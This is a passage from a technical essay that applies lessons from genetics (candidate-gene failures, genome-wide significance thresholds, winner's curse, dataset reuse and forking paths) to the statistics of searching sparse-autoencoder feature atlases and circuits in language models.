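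In 2019 a group of geneticists tested 18 much-studied depression genes in data from 621,214 people. They preregistered their analyses, each of which included between 62,138 and 443,264 people. For 16 of the genes, most studies had focused on one variant, and the geneticists tested each of these variants against eight measures of depression at a lenient significance threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003. One of the roughly 130 tests passed, which would happen by chance about a third of the time. None of the roughly 500 tests for interactions with trauma or hardship passed, and the 18 genes as a set were no more associated with depression than other genes.

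The data were good enough to show real influences. For example, people who had suffered childhood trauma had 1.66 times the odds of depression. In simulations, samples of this size would almost always have revealed effects large enough for a study of 1,000 people to detect, even if half of the diagnoses had been assigned at random. One gene, for the dopamine receptor DRD2, did show a strong association when the group combined all of its variants, but only in one of two datasets. Kamran and colleagues report that later genome-wide work also points to DRD2, so that guess may have been right, but the candidate-gene studies gave researchers no way to tell it from the wrong ones.

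Research on chronic fatigue syndrome followed the same course. *Genetic risk factors of ME/CFS* (Dibble, McGrath and Ponting, 2020) discusses a study that tested nine variants in the gene NR3C1 in 40 patients and 42 controls. Four variants had p below 0.05, but none passed the Bonferroni threshold for nine tests. Dibble and colleagues looked up the same four in UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people, of whom 1,829 reported a diagnosis. The p-values there were 0.96, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.97. Self-reported diagnoses are imprecise, so this doesn't rule out a small effect. But when the team looked up the variants from 11 earlier studies, the p-values were spread between 0 and 1 with no excess of small ones, as expected for variants picked at random.

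*Association Claims in the Sequencing Era* (Pulit, Leusink and colleagues, 2014) cites a review of 166 associations across diseases, each with more than two follow-up studies, of which six replicated.

### Searching the whole genome

A genome-wide association study measures hundreds of thousands of variants in thousands of people and tests every one in the same way, so researchers don't have to guess which genes matter. The study can also skip most variants, because neighbours on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so one allele predicts another. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium and measure it with r², which runs from 0 (no prediction) to 1 (perfect prediction). According to *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* (Hastie, Padmanabhan and Dominiczak, 2010), a measured "tag" variant covers an unmeasured one well if r² is at least 0.8.

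The drawback is that a significant result identifies only a region, or locus, and any variant in it that is correlated with the tag could be responsible. Dibble and colleagues add that the gene that variant affects is usually not the nearest one.

The usual threshold is the Bonferroni correction for a million independent tests:

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000005, or 5 in 100 million

Hastie and colleagues credit this proposal to the geneticists Risch and Merikangas. The million is an estimate of how many independent tests the common variants in a genome amount to, after accounting for their correlations. In 2005 the International HapMap Consortium, which mapped common variants in several populations, used permutation to estimate that there were about 150 independent tests for every 500,000 letters of DNA. A genome of 3 billion letters has 6,000 such stretches, which gives 900,000 tests and a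 threshold of 5.5 in 100 million.

*Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* separates this number from the number of variants a study measures. A team that measures 300,000 variants uses the same threshold as a team that measures 5 million, so testing fewer variants doesn't make the threshold more lenient.

### The argument from odds

The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a group of more than 50 British research teams, argued in 2007 for a strict threshold without counting tests at all. It had compared 2,000 cases of each of seven diseases with 3,000 shared controls, and it asked how likely a significant result was to be true. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, give the general formula:

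odds that a significant result is true = prior odds × power / threshold

The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the data. The consortium assumed a million independent regions of the genome and about ten detectable genes for a disease, so the odds that a given region matters are about 1 to 100,000. With a power of 0.5 and a threshold of 5 in 10 million, the calculation is

(1 / 100,000) × (0.5 / 0.0000005) = 10

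A significant result is then ten times as likely to be true as false. The table varies the assumptions.

| Threshold | Power | Odds that a significant result is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 5 in 10 million | 0.05 | 1 to 1 |
| 5 in 10 million | 0.5 | 10 to 1 |
| 5 in 100 million | 0.5 | 100 to 1 |

The consortium's results fitted the prediction. It found 24 associations past its threshold, and about half were already known. Other teams had tried to replicate some of the new ones by publication, and all but one of those replicated.

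*The genetic aspects of multiple sclerosis* arrives at the same prior odds, 1 to 100,000, from a different count. It starts with about 10 million common variants, of which perhaps 100 affect the disease. It concludes that results with p between 0.05 and 0.001 are nearly always false positives, even in studies with high power.

The formula doesn't include the number of tests, so someone who tests a single variant picked at random needs as strict a threshold as someone who tests a million. Although candidate-gene researchers often tested only a few variants, a threshold of 0.05 would have been acceptable only if their biological reasoning had already made the association fairly likely. However good the reasoning was, with 6% power a result below 0.05 multiplies the prior odds by only 0.06/0.05, or 1.2.

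Biological reasoning can still count if researchers express it as prior odds. Curtis, Vine and Knight (2007), in *A pragmatic suggestion for dealing with results for candidate genes*, propose higher prior odds for regions that earlier work has implicated. They multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio of e^(χ²/2), where χ² is the test statistic that corresponds to the p-value. For p = 0.001, the ratio is about 224. Even if earlier evidence had raised a variant's prior odds from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a result with that p-value would be more than four times as likely to be false as true.

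Even that estimate overstates the evidence for the variant. Bayarri and colleagues show that, under reasonable assumptions, the evidence in a p-value is at most 1/(−e × p × ln p), which is about 53 for p = 0.001 and about 2.5 for p = 0.05. Using 53 instead of 224 makes the odds against the variant about 19 to 1.

### Winner's curse

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance. Geneticists call this the winner's curse.

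The depression variant has a true odds ratio of 1.044. In a study of 345 people, half of them cases, the estimated odds ratio must be at least 1.35 to reach p < 0.05 (or at most 0.74, which is in the wrong direction). On the logarithmic scale geneticists use for effects, 1.35 is about seven times the true size. A second team that believes this estimate will calculate that it needs about 700 people for 80% power. Its real power with that sample is about 7%, so the replication will very likely fail even though the effect is real.

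A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse unless the sample grows too. With 34,100 people, estimates of this variant's effect that pass the 0.05 threshold are on average about 12% too large. With the same sample and a threshold of 5 in 100 million, an estimate passes only if it is almost twice the true effect.

The top feature in an atlas search is selected in the same way. If a researcher ranks 81,920 features by their difference between two sets of prompts, the top feature's measured difference is probably too large, even when the feature is real. Measuring it again on new prompts removes this bias and is much easier than recruiting another 34,100 people.

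### Bigger samples, ancestry and replication

The new threshold was useful only in studies with far more people than any one team could recruit, so research groups pooled their data in international consortia. The first large consortium study of depression had 9,240 cases and found essentially nothing. The table shows the later studies that Kamran and colleagues list.

| Cases | Controls | Loci past the threshold |
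|---|---|---|
| 75,607 | 231,747 | 15 |
| 113,769 | 208,811 | 14 |
| 135,458 | 344,901 | 44 |
| 246,363 | 561,190 | 102 |
| 366,434 | 847,433 | 178 |

These studies share many participants, so they aren't independent replications of one another. But Kamran and colleagues report that the largest study's findings replicated in a separate sample of 1.3 million people.

Larger samples don't fix a bad comparison between cases and controls. The standard example in genetics is population stratification. Suppose an allele has no effect on a disease but has a frequency of 60% in the north of a country and 40% in the south. If 70% of the cases but only 50% of the controls come from the north, the allele's frequency will be 54% in cases and 50% in controls. With 2,000 cases and 3,000 controls, p is about 0.0001. With ten times as many people, p for this false association falls well below the threshold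 of 5 in 100 million.

Geneticists now routinely check for false associations caused by differences in ancestry. Genomic control uses variants with no connection to the disease to measure how inflated the test statistics are, then scales all the results down accordingly. Another method computes principal components, which summarize the main patterns of ancestry in the data, and adjusts every test for them. The Wellcome Trust consortium also compared its two control groups, one from a 1958 birth cohort and the other from blood donors, and found few large differences. Neither group had been chosen for a disease, so such differences would have exposed a fault in the sampling or the laboratory work.

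Laboratory differences can distort results as much as differences in ancestry. Pulit and colleagues describe a genome-wide study of longevity that used two kinds of measuring chip and failed to correct for the difference between them. Other geneticists noticed the false associations after publication, and the study was retracted.

The last reform was a stricter idea of replication. Researchers had claimed, for example, to confirm a link between the gene DTNBP1 and schizophrenia, but different studies blamed different alleles. In *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007), a working group of the US National Cancer Institute and National Human Genome Research Institute suggested these criteria:

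- The new sample should be large enough to distinguish the proposed effect from none, and preferably independent of the first.
- Researchers should study the same or a very similar trait in a similar population.
- The effect should have the same direction and a similar size, for the same variant or one with an r² close to 1.
- The result should first reach significance under the genetic model of the original report.
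- Where possible, an analysis of both datasets together should give a smaller p-value than the first study alone.

The group also asked authors to disclose every attempt at replication they knew of, including failures, and urged journals to publish good negative studies.

Parkinson's disease research provides a recent test of the common threshold. *Novel Parkinson's Disease Genetic Risk Factors Within and Across European Populations* (Leonard, 2025) combined data from 63,555 cases, 17,700 people with an affected parent and about 1.75 million controls. At the genome-wide threshold, the analysis recovered 66 of 78 loci from one earlier study, 10 of 11 from another and 65 of 78 from a third. These rates range from 83% to 91%, compared with 4% for the 166 candidate associations. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer method's advantage, because Leonard's data include cohorts from the earlier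 studies, so any chance results in those cohorts carry over.

### A threshold for an atlas

Applying the genetic rule to an atlas means dividing 0.05 by the number of features in it. Gemma Scope 2 has 51,806,208 SAE features for the 27B base model, so the threshold would be about 1 in a billion.

A strict threshold requires surprisingly few extra prompts. The table shows how many prompts a researcher needs for 80% power at each threshold, relative to a single test at 0.05. It assumes normally distributed test statistics and the same true effect at every threshold.

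| Search | Tests | Threshold | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature chosen in advance | 1 | 0.05 | 1× |
| One dictionary | 32,768 | 1.5 in a million | 4.1× |
| Common variants in the human genome | 1,000,000 | 5 in 100 million | 5.0× |
| Gemma Scope 2, 27B base model | 51,806,208 | 1 in a billion | 6.2× |

Searching the whole atlas instead of one dictionary means testing about 1,600 times as many features, but it requires only 1.5 times as many prompts. A researcher who can run enough prompts for a properly corrected search of one dictionary can usually run enough to use the atlas-wide threshold. Adopting that threshold would remove the temptation to search many layers but correct only for the one reported.

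The number of independent tests must be well below 52 million, because the dictionaries overlap. The permutation method would work here as well. Researchers would shuffle the tags on the prompts many times, record the smallest p-value in the atlas each time, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of these minimums fall below. The threshold would depend on the prompts, because two features that always fire together on legal documents may never do so in poetry.

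A threshold also protects only against errors that the p-values account for. Dibble and colleagues compare five groups' genome-wide analyses of the same UK Biobank patients. Three of the groups reported a total of four variants with p-values below 5 in 100 million, and no two groups reported the same variant. Two of the four were so rare that all the carriers could have been cases by chance, and a third was probably a measurement error.

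SAE features are often rare in the same way. Suppose a feature fires on only a few prompts, all of them in one of two equally large sets. It would have to fire on about 31 prompts for a valid test to give a p-value of 1 in a billion. If the software reports a p-value that small for a feature that fired on six, its formula doesn't suit the data.

### Where the comparison with genetics holds

Genetics gives strong grounds for distrusting plausible explanations. A link to serotonin was a better reason for choosing a gene than most feature labels are for choosing a feature, yet it led to hundreds of unreliable results. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* (Wong, Arathimos and colleagues, 2023) tested candidate genes more carefully. Animal research had linked this signalling system to mood and appetite, so the study tested 15 variants in its genes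 against 17 definitions of depression, anxiety and metabolic disease. The broadest definition of depression covered 367,445 people. No associations remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Three variants from an earlier genome-wide study of depression were significant, one with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Both studies used UK Biobank data, so this result was a check on the method, not a new replication.

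A plausible story deserves even less weight in an atlas search, because the researcher usually reads the labels after seeing the scores. *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* warns that researchers are strongly tempted to invent biological explanations after the fact. It accepts a more lenient threshold for favoured variants only if the researchers declare it before the analysis starts. The same rule would suit feature labels. Someone who expects a feature labeled "excessive praise" to matter can name it before running the search.

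In both fields, correlations make it hard to tell which variant or feature is responsible for an effect. A tag variant can stand in for the variant that matters. Similarly, the GPT-2 feature labeled "cryptographic keys" ranked first in one set of prompts, but close competitors outranked it in others. Geneticists dealt with this by reporting a locus without specifying which variant was responsible, and interpretability researchers could do the same with a group of correlated features. They would have to find the group by measuring correlations, though, because features have no equivalent of position on a chromosome and related ones can sit in different layers.

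A difference in length between two sets of prompts confounds a comparison of them, just as a difference in ancestry confounds a comparison of cases and controls. A larger sample makes the resulting error look more certain.

### Where it breaks down

A variant is a fact about human DNA, and a laboratory in another country can measure the same position in other people. A feature comes from a training run. Another dictionary for the same model, with a different width or random starting point, will have partly different features, so there may be nothing to look up. (What should count as replication for a model is therefore a harder question than it was for genes.)

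The number of tests is also partly a choice. The wide dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have sixteen times as many features as the narrow ones, so the threshold for one dictionary can differ sixteenfold for the same model. Including the chat version and a second sparsity setting would lower the atlas-wide threshold fourfold. Geneticists can treat a million tests as a rough constant for a population, but an atlas-wide threshold would be a convention for one release, and its publisher would have to state it.

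The argument from odds is also harder to apply to features. Geneticists can now use thousands of replicated associations to judge how many variants affect a typical disease. Researchers studying features have no comparable record, so they mostly have to guess the prior odds that a given feature matters for sycophancy.

Activations also differ from genes in what can cause them. People inherit their genetic variants before they fall ill, so the illness can't have produced the variants. Dibble and colleagues contrast variants with molecules in the blood, whose levels may differ in patients only because patients move less. A feature's activation is more like the level of such a molecule, since the model computes it in response to the text, and it may reflect something that merely accompanies the behaviour. Interpretability researchers do have an advantage, because they can remove a feature and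 run the model again, while geneticists can't run a comparable test on a patient's DNA.

The most important difference from genetics is the price of data. Each additional patient costs money, which for years kept genetic studies from detecting very small effects. Prompts cost almost nothing, so studies of models can detect such effects easily. Suppose a feature's average activation differs between two sets of prompts by one hundredth of a standard deviation, perhaps because one set has slightly more question marks. With about 970,000 prompts in each set, a test has 80% power to detect this difference at a significance threshold of 1 in a billion. At 50 tokens per prompt, the two sets total about 97 million tokens, a small fraction of what Google used to train a single dictionary.

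Features differ at least slightly between most pairs of prompt sets. With enough prompts, a large part of an atlas could therefore pass any fixed threshold, and the p-values would mostly reflect how many prompts the researcher could run. A threshold for models also needs a minimum effect size, fixed before the search. Researchers would then test whether the difference exceeds, say, a fifth of a standard deviation, and extra prompts would make the result more accurate without turning trivial differences into discoveries.

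## Many teams testing the same data over time

Researchers who correct for multiple tests usually count only their own, but hundreds of teams may use a popular atlas over several years. Neuroscientists have faced this problem longer, because many publish their brain scans for others to reuse. Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020) argue in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* that later users of such data often need to correct for earlier users' tests as well.

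### Why a new paper is not a new family

Their example is a dataset with three variables. A researcher tests whether the first variable is related to the second and gets p = 0.001, then tests whether it is related to the third and gets p = 0.04. The Bonferroni threshold for two tests is 0.025, so the researcher reports one finding. If the researcher instead runs only the first test, then publishes the result and the data, someone else can download the data, run the second test, get the same 0.04 and compare it with 0.05. The literature then contains two findings from the same data and tests.

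The argument that something has gone wrong here has four steps:

1. If one researcher runs a family of tests together, the tests need a joint correction.
2. Spreading the same tests over several papers changes two things: time passes between the tests, and different people run them.
3. A time gap can't create a new family. If it could, researchers could avoid the correction by waiting a month between tests.
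4. A change of researcher can't create one either. If it could, researchers could avoid the correction by giving each test to a different colleague.

Tests spread over several papers need the same care as tests in one paper. Thompson and colleagues recall a demonstration in which a brain scan of a dead salmon showed "activity" because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. If the scan were public and each team tested a different part of it, every false finding would look properly analysed.

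Later researchers also know the earlier results. Step 2 leaves out this third change, which makes the problem worse. *Data Gluttony* (Dale, Rodu and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who reads a published result, builds a related hypothesis from it and tests that hypothesis on the same data, which it calls an indirect form of peeking at the data. If the original result was luck, the same lucky pattern will tend to support the new hypothesis too.

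### The objection from separate questions

The strongest reply is that tests of separate questions belong to separate families. A team studying sleep doesn't tighten its significance threshold just because another team used the same volunteers to study eyesight. In the example, if the person who got p = 0.04 chose that single test in advance, the chance of a false positive was 5% whatever anyone else did.

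Thompson and colleagues accept that separate questions can form separate families of tests. Their rule of thumb is that separate teams need a joint correction if a single team running all the same tests would have needed one. The rule only requires people to give the same answer for several papers as they would for one. It doesn't define a family, and statisticians disagree even about simple cases. On a strict definition, research is confirmatory only if the researcher preregistered it before seeing the data. Almost all reuse of published data is then exploratory, which puts it into one very large family.

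A reviewer of the article objected that a hypothesis with good support from theory and other datasets should not lose support because other people ran different tests on the same data. Thompson and colleagues replied that a dataset becomes less useful only if its users correct for the growing number of tests. The reviewer is right about a single hypothesis because, as geneticists found, the odds that a significant result is true depend on the prior odds, the power and the threshold, not on how many other tests people ran. But the prior odds may fall as a dataset ages if researchers test the more plausible ideas first. A threshold that worked for the tenth hypothesis may then let through mostly false findings by the thousandth.

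The objection is weaker for an atlas search, because researchers usually have no hypothesis about a particular feature until they see the ranking. If one team searches layer 20 for sycophancy and another searches layer 30 for it, both searches belong to one family under the rule of thumb. A team looking for French grammar can reasonably treat its search as a separate family.

### One set of brain scans, 182 possible papers

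*Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* also reports a trial on data from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain scans and behavioural measures from about 1,200 people. The trial related 182 behavioural and psychological measures to the thickness of the brain's outer layer in 68 places, for a total of 12,376 tests. Correcting for all the tests together gave 2 findings with either Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg. When each measure was instead treated as a separate paper that corrected only for its own 68 tests, Bonferroni gave 30 findings in 29 papers and Benjamini-Hochberg gave 44 in 30.

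Thompson and colleagues take the increase as a sign of false positives, but chance probably doesn't explain all of it. If no association were real, each paper using Bonferroni would have at most a 5% chance of reporting anything, so 182 papers should produce about 9 positive ones on average, but the analysis produced 29. Some of the extra findings may be real associations that are too weak to survive a correction for 12,376 tests. Others may arise because many participants are twins or siblings, whom an ordinary regression treats as unrelated. A reviewer suggested scrambling the data to remove any real associations, which would have shown how many positive papers chance alone produces. The trial does show that the same tests on the same people can yield 2 findings or 30, depending on how researchers divide the tests into papers.

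Chance could also have produced an unusually high count, because false positives cluster when tests share data, just as they do when features are correlated. Dale, Rodu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error*, measure this clustering by the variance in the number of false positives. For C tests at threshold α, with nothing real to find, the variance is Cα(1 − α) if the tests are independent and can rise to C²α(1 − α) if they are perfectly correlated. With 100 tests at 0.05, the expected number of false positives is 5 in both cases. Independent tests nearly always give between 1 and 10, while perfectly correlated tests give none 95% of the time and 100 the other 5%. The familywise error rate is 99% for the independent tests but only 5% for the correlated ones, so Dale and colleagues consider it the wrong measure for a shared dataset.

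One proposal is for each team to analyse only a random part of the data. Two teams that each draw a tenth will have about a tenth of their samples in common, which limits the correlation between their test statistics to about 0.1. The teams don't need to coordinate, but they lose statistical power. Thompson and colleagues had already received a similar suggestion from a reviewer, and replied that earlier results from the dataset could still influence how later teams design their analyses.

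### Three ways to ration the threshold

The ordinary Bonferroni correction requires the total number of tests, which nobody knows while a dataset is still in use. Thompson and colleagues compare three procedures that set a threshold for each test as it arrives.

Alpha-spending limits the sum of all the tests' significance thresholds to 0.05. In the version tried, each test's threshold is half of what remains of that total. This keeps the familywise error rate below 0.05 however many tests teams run.

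Alpha-investing also starts with a budget, but discoveries replenish it. A test at threshold α reduces the budget by α/(1 − α) if it finds nothing and adds 0.05 if it finds something. Foster and Stine show in *Alpha-Investing* that this method controls the expected number of false positives divided by the expected number of findings, a ratio similar to the FDR. They note that this is a weaker guarantee than control of the FDR itself.

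Alpha-debt, a correction introduced by Thompson and colleagues, gives the ith test on a dataset a significance threshold of 0.05/i. Each new threshold accounts for all the earlier tests, but earlier findings aren't rechecked against it, so the chance of at least one false positive grows. That chance is at most the sum of the thresholds, which is about 15% after 10 tests and 26% after 100.

The table shows the thresholds when alpha-investing, like alpha-spending, starts with 0.05 and stakes half of what remains on each test.

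| Procedure | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.0063 | 0.0031 | 0.00005 |
| Alpha-investing, no findings | 0.025 | 0.0122 | 0.0060 | 0.0030 | 0.00005 |
| Alpha-investing, a finding on test 1 only | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.0237 | 0.0116 | 0.0002 |
| Alpha-debt | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0167 | 0.0125 | 0.005 |

Results depend heavily on the order of the tests. When the 182 behaviours came in random order, alpha-spending averaged 0.33 findings, alpha-investing 0.48 and alpha-debt 2.77, compared with 2 for the joint correction. The two strongest associations were usually tested after most of the budget had been used. When these two tended to come early, the averages were 2.58, 3.54 and 3.49, respectively. Smaller stakes would slow the decline in the thresholds but not stop it.

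Thompson and colleagues want a procedure to meet three aims: the team that collected the data should lose nothing by sharing it, anyone should be able to use the data, and the error rate should not rise. None of the three procedures meets all of these aims.

- Alpha-spending holds the error rate steady, but the original team has to accept a stricter threshold, and everyone has a reason to keep other users out.
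- Alpha-investing requires a complete, dated record of every test, which is incompatible with open access. If people reported only their successes, the budget would grow, and after two reported findings the threshold for the third test would be 0.075, more lenient than no correction at all. Thompson and colleagues judge that this procedure preserves the incentive to share, although with half the budget at stake the original team also starts at 0.025.
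- Alpha-debt leaves the original team's threshold alone and needs only a count of earlier tests, but it lets the error rate rise.

Another approach is to make the dataset grow. In *Generalized Alpha Investing*, Aharoni and Rosset (2013) describe a database whose users contribute new samples for each test they run. In their example, a researcher needs 857 samples for a planned test at a threshold of 0.05. Another user's test uses up 0.001, leaving 0.049. The planned test now needs 863 samples to keep the same power, so the other user contributes the six extra. This works for an unlimited series of tests, but a manager has to approve each one. For a language model, the new samples would just be more prompts.

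### What people reuse when they reuse an atlas

The argument for correcting across papers depends on the dataset being a fixed, random sample from a larger population. Stored activations fit this description well. Suppose a feature fires on 12 of the 36,864 passages used for Neuronpedia's pages, and by chance 9 of the 12 are about court cases. Every visitor sees the same 12 passages, so a hundred teams who conclude that the feature is about law have no more evidence than the first team had.

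A dictionary is different because, for a claim about one of its features, it is the whole population rather than a sample. The feature's direction is a list of numbers that stays the same however many people search for it. Random variation comes from the prompts, so a team that writes new prompts has a new sample.

New prompts aren't enough to test a claim about the model itself, such as that it represents honesty as a single direction, because another dictionary for the same model might not support the claim. *Overfitting the Literature to One Set of Stimuli and Data* raises the same concern about a set of brain recordings made while people looked at 92 objects. So many studies have used these recordings that the studies' conclusions may hold only for that dataset.

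Correcting for the number of tests can't fix a wrong label either, but checking the label on new text can.

| Claim | Evidence | Does reuse weaken the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| This feature fires mostly on legal text | Stored activations | Yes, because every team sees the same passages |
| This feature fires more when the model flatters | A public set of prompts | Yes, especially if earlier results on those prompts suggested the feature |
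| This feature fires more when the model flatters | New prompts, with the feature named beforehand | No, but unpublished failures can still mislead readers |
| Removing this feature changes this particular reply | A rerun of the model on one prompt | No, because anyone can repeat it |
| The model represents honesty as a single direction | One dictionary | Yes, until someone tries other dictionaries |

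The tendency for failed studies to go unpublished is known as the file-drawer problem. Suppose 200 teams each write their own prompts and test one feature that has no connection to the behaviour. At a threshold of 0.05, about 10 of them will get a positive result. If only those 10 publish, readers see ten apparently sound papers and none of the 190 failures. With a language model, this is easy to correct by repeating the tests on new prompts. If someone repeated all ten, on average only 0.5 would give a positive result again.

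### Why nobody can count the tests

Correcting across papers requires at least a rough count of earlier tests. Published papers are the easiest to count, but each may rest on many tests, and other tests never lead to a paper. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) reports over 2,000 papers using one collection of data on Alzheimer's disease and nearly 15,000 using a large American health survey. OpenNeuro, a public repository of brain scans, distributed 406 terabytes of data in the year to April 2021. *The OpenNeuro resource for sharing of neuroscience data* states that reuse is "not directly measurable" and counts publications instead, finding 165.

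Tests on an atlas are even harder to count. People can download a dictionary and search it on their own computers, and sorting one list compares 81,920 features at once. It isn't clear whether someone who scrolls through that list and then stops has run 81,920 tests or none. The *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, from 2025, require authors to declare any other studies they know of that put the same question to the same dataset. This helps with parallel papers, but not with abandoned searches by people the authors don't know.

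A team that can run new prompts can safely use a high estimate of the number of earlier searches. If it assumes that others have already searched the same 32,768-feature dictionary 1,000 times, its Bonferroni threshold falls to about 1.5 in a billion. It then needs about 1.5 times as many prompts as it would if it corrected only for its own search. If it assumes a million earlier searches, it needs about twice as many. A team that relies on stored activations can't add data, so a stricter threshold makes it miss more real effects.

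### How much reuse has damaged test sets

Machine-learning researchers usually keep back part of their data as a test set, or holdout, to measure how well a finished model works on examples it hasn't seen. If they measure a model, adjust it and measure again many times, the result may be a form of overfitting, in which the model suits that test set but does worse on other data.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how severely reusing a holdout set can inflate results. Its simulation used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, picked the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, and combined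 them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the variables.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. When the analyst asks a question, such as how accurate a classifier is, the program compares the answers from the training data and the holdout. If they are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a set amount, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and counts the question against the analyst's budget. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that no more than roughly the square of that size are overfitted guesses. In the simulation it prevented the false success, and when 20 of the variables carried a weak signal, the analyst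 still found a good classifier. It works only if analysts never see the holdout, so someone would have to keep a set of prompts secret.

Overfitting of this kind seems to be much milder in practice. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited competitions on the website Kaggle as clear evidence of it. In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues checked 120 of these competitions for *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle scores each entry on one part of the test set during the competition and on another part only at the end, so an overfitted entry should do worse on the second part. In the four competitions scored on accuracy that had the most entries, one with over 35,000, the two scores nearly matched. Even among the top tenth of entries, the gap was no more than about one percentage point.

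Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps. One had two parts that differed systematically, and the others had very little test data. One of those had about 4,000 examples, but they came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues found more mismatches than their model of pure chance predicted, especially among the best entries, but the effects were small. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, and they suspect that differences between test data and the data people care about are a bigger problem than reuse.

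These results are reassuring about using a large public set of prompts to compare complete methods, but less so about searching for features. A Kaggle entrant gets one score for a whole model, whereas a researcher searching an atlas gets a score for every feature and picks the highest. That is much closer to what Dwork and colleagues' simulated analyst did.

Feature searches also often use far fewer than 10,000 examples. The study of GPT-2's failures, for instance, used 300 prompts. If a researcher compares two sets of 150 prompts, the luckiest of 81,920 unrelated features will differ between them by about half a standard deviation. With 5,000 prompts in each set, it will differ by less than a tenth. (Both figures assume that the features are independent and their averages roughly normal.)

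A competition entry also only has to predict well, whichever variables it uses. A claim about a feature can fail on new prompts even when the prediction holds up, as happened with GPT-2's "cryptographic keys" feature.

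## Flexible analysis by people and by AI agents

The corrections described so far use the number of tests that researchers ran. That number can be too low even when everyone reports it honestly, because a researcher who ran one test might have run a different one if the data had looked different. Nearly every analysis involves researcher degrees of freedom, which are defensible choices that researchers could have made differently, changing the result. AI agents now make many of these choices too, in minutes and for a dollar or two per analysis.

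### One test chosen after seeing the data

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a feature fires more when a model gives in to a false claim. Half of the prompts are about medicine and half about history. The researcher plots the averages, sees a larger difference in the medical prompts, thinks of a good reason why flattery would matter more there, and runs a single test on those prompts. If the history prompts had shown the larger difference, the researcher would have tested those instead. When the feature has no connection with the behaviour, this single test gives p < 0.05 about 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²), the same rate as running both tests and reporting the lower p-value.

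In *The garden of forking paths* (2013), Gelman and Loken argue that a single analysis can have a multiple-testing problem even if the researcher stated the hypothesis in advance and did no p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant). In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Gelman describes a common defence. A researcher notices a pattern among men but not women, tests it, and tells critics that one comparison can't be p-hacking. Gelman and Loken answer that the researcher still chose that comparison based on the data.

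Gelman also counts choices in preparing the data as forking paths. Rubin gives the example of a researcher who predicts that men have higher self-esteem than women, finds that the scores are skewed, and takes their logarithm to suit the planned test. An interpretability researcher might similarly drop very long prompts after looking at the activations.

Some of these choices are harmless because the researcher makes them without seeing which prompts carry which tag. A test that shuffles the tags then stays valid, since the researcher would have made the same choices under any shuffle. Hiding the tags while cleaning the data is therefore an easy precaution.

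### 4,680 versions of one study

A search for features in a 26-layer model, such as Gemma 2 2B, might offer these options:

| Choice | Options | Why the results overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 26 | The residual stream carries much of its content from one layer to the next |
| Dictionary width | 3 | All three dictionaries reconstruct the same activations |
| Discovery score | 4 | Every score uses the same activations and tags |
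| Cut-off | 5 | The top 10 features are also in the top 20 |
| Prompt set | 3 | The sets test the same behaviour in different words |

Together they give 26 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 4,680 versions of the study. Adding three levels of sparsity and five steering strengths would raise the total to 70,200.

If there is no real effect and each of the 4,680 versions ends in one valid test at 0.05, an average of 234 will be significant. The tests are not independent because of the overlaps in the table, so the significant versions will tend to occur together, as false positives do among correlated features.

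Overlap between analyses lowers the risk of a false positive from choosing freely among them, but doesn't remove it. Picking the better of two tests gives a false positive 9.75% of the time if the tests are independent, and about 7% of the time if their test statistics correlate at 0.9. If the 4,680 versions vary as much as 60 independent tests would, a researcher who can pick any of them has a 95% chance of finding a false positive.

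### How much circuits change with the data and settings

Research on circuits has measured the effect of such choices directly. A circuit is a small part of a model's internal network that supposedly carries out a task. To find one, software scores each connection, or edge, by giving it the value it would have had on a corrupted prompt, such as one with a different name:

importance of an edge = output with the edge's value replaced − output with the edge left alone

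Exact scores require running the model separately for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradients at several points between the normal and the corrupted prompt. The software then combines the scores over many prompts and keeps the important edges.

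*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested how stable the results are in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: indirect-object identification, subject-verb agreement, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt. In GPT-2 small, even the exact score of an edge typically varied between prompts by about half its average. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the variation often exceeded the average. An attribution map for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to other prompts.

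Méloux and colleagues compared whole circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. They made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and reran EAP-IG on each. The average index was 0.561. At that average, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges.

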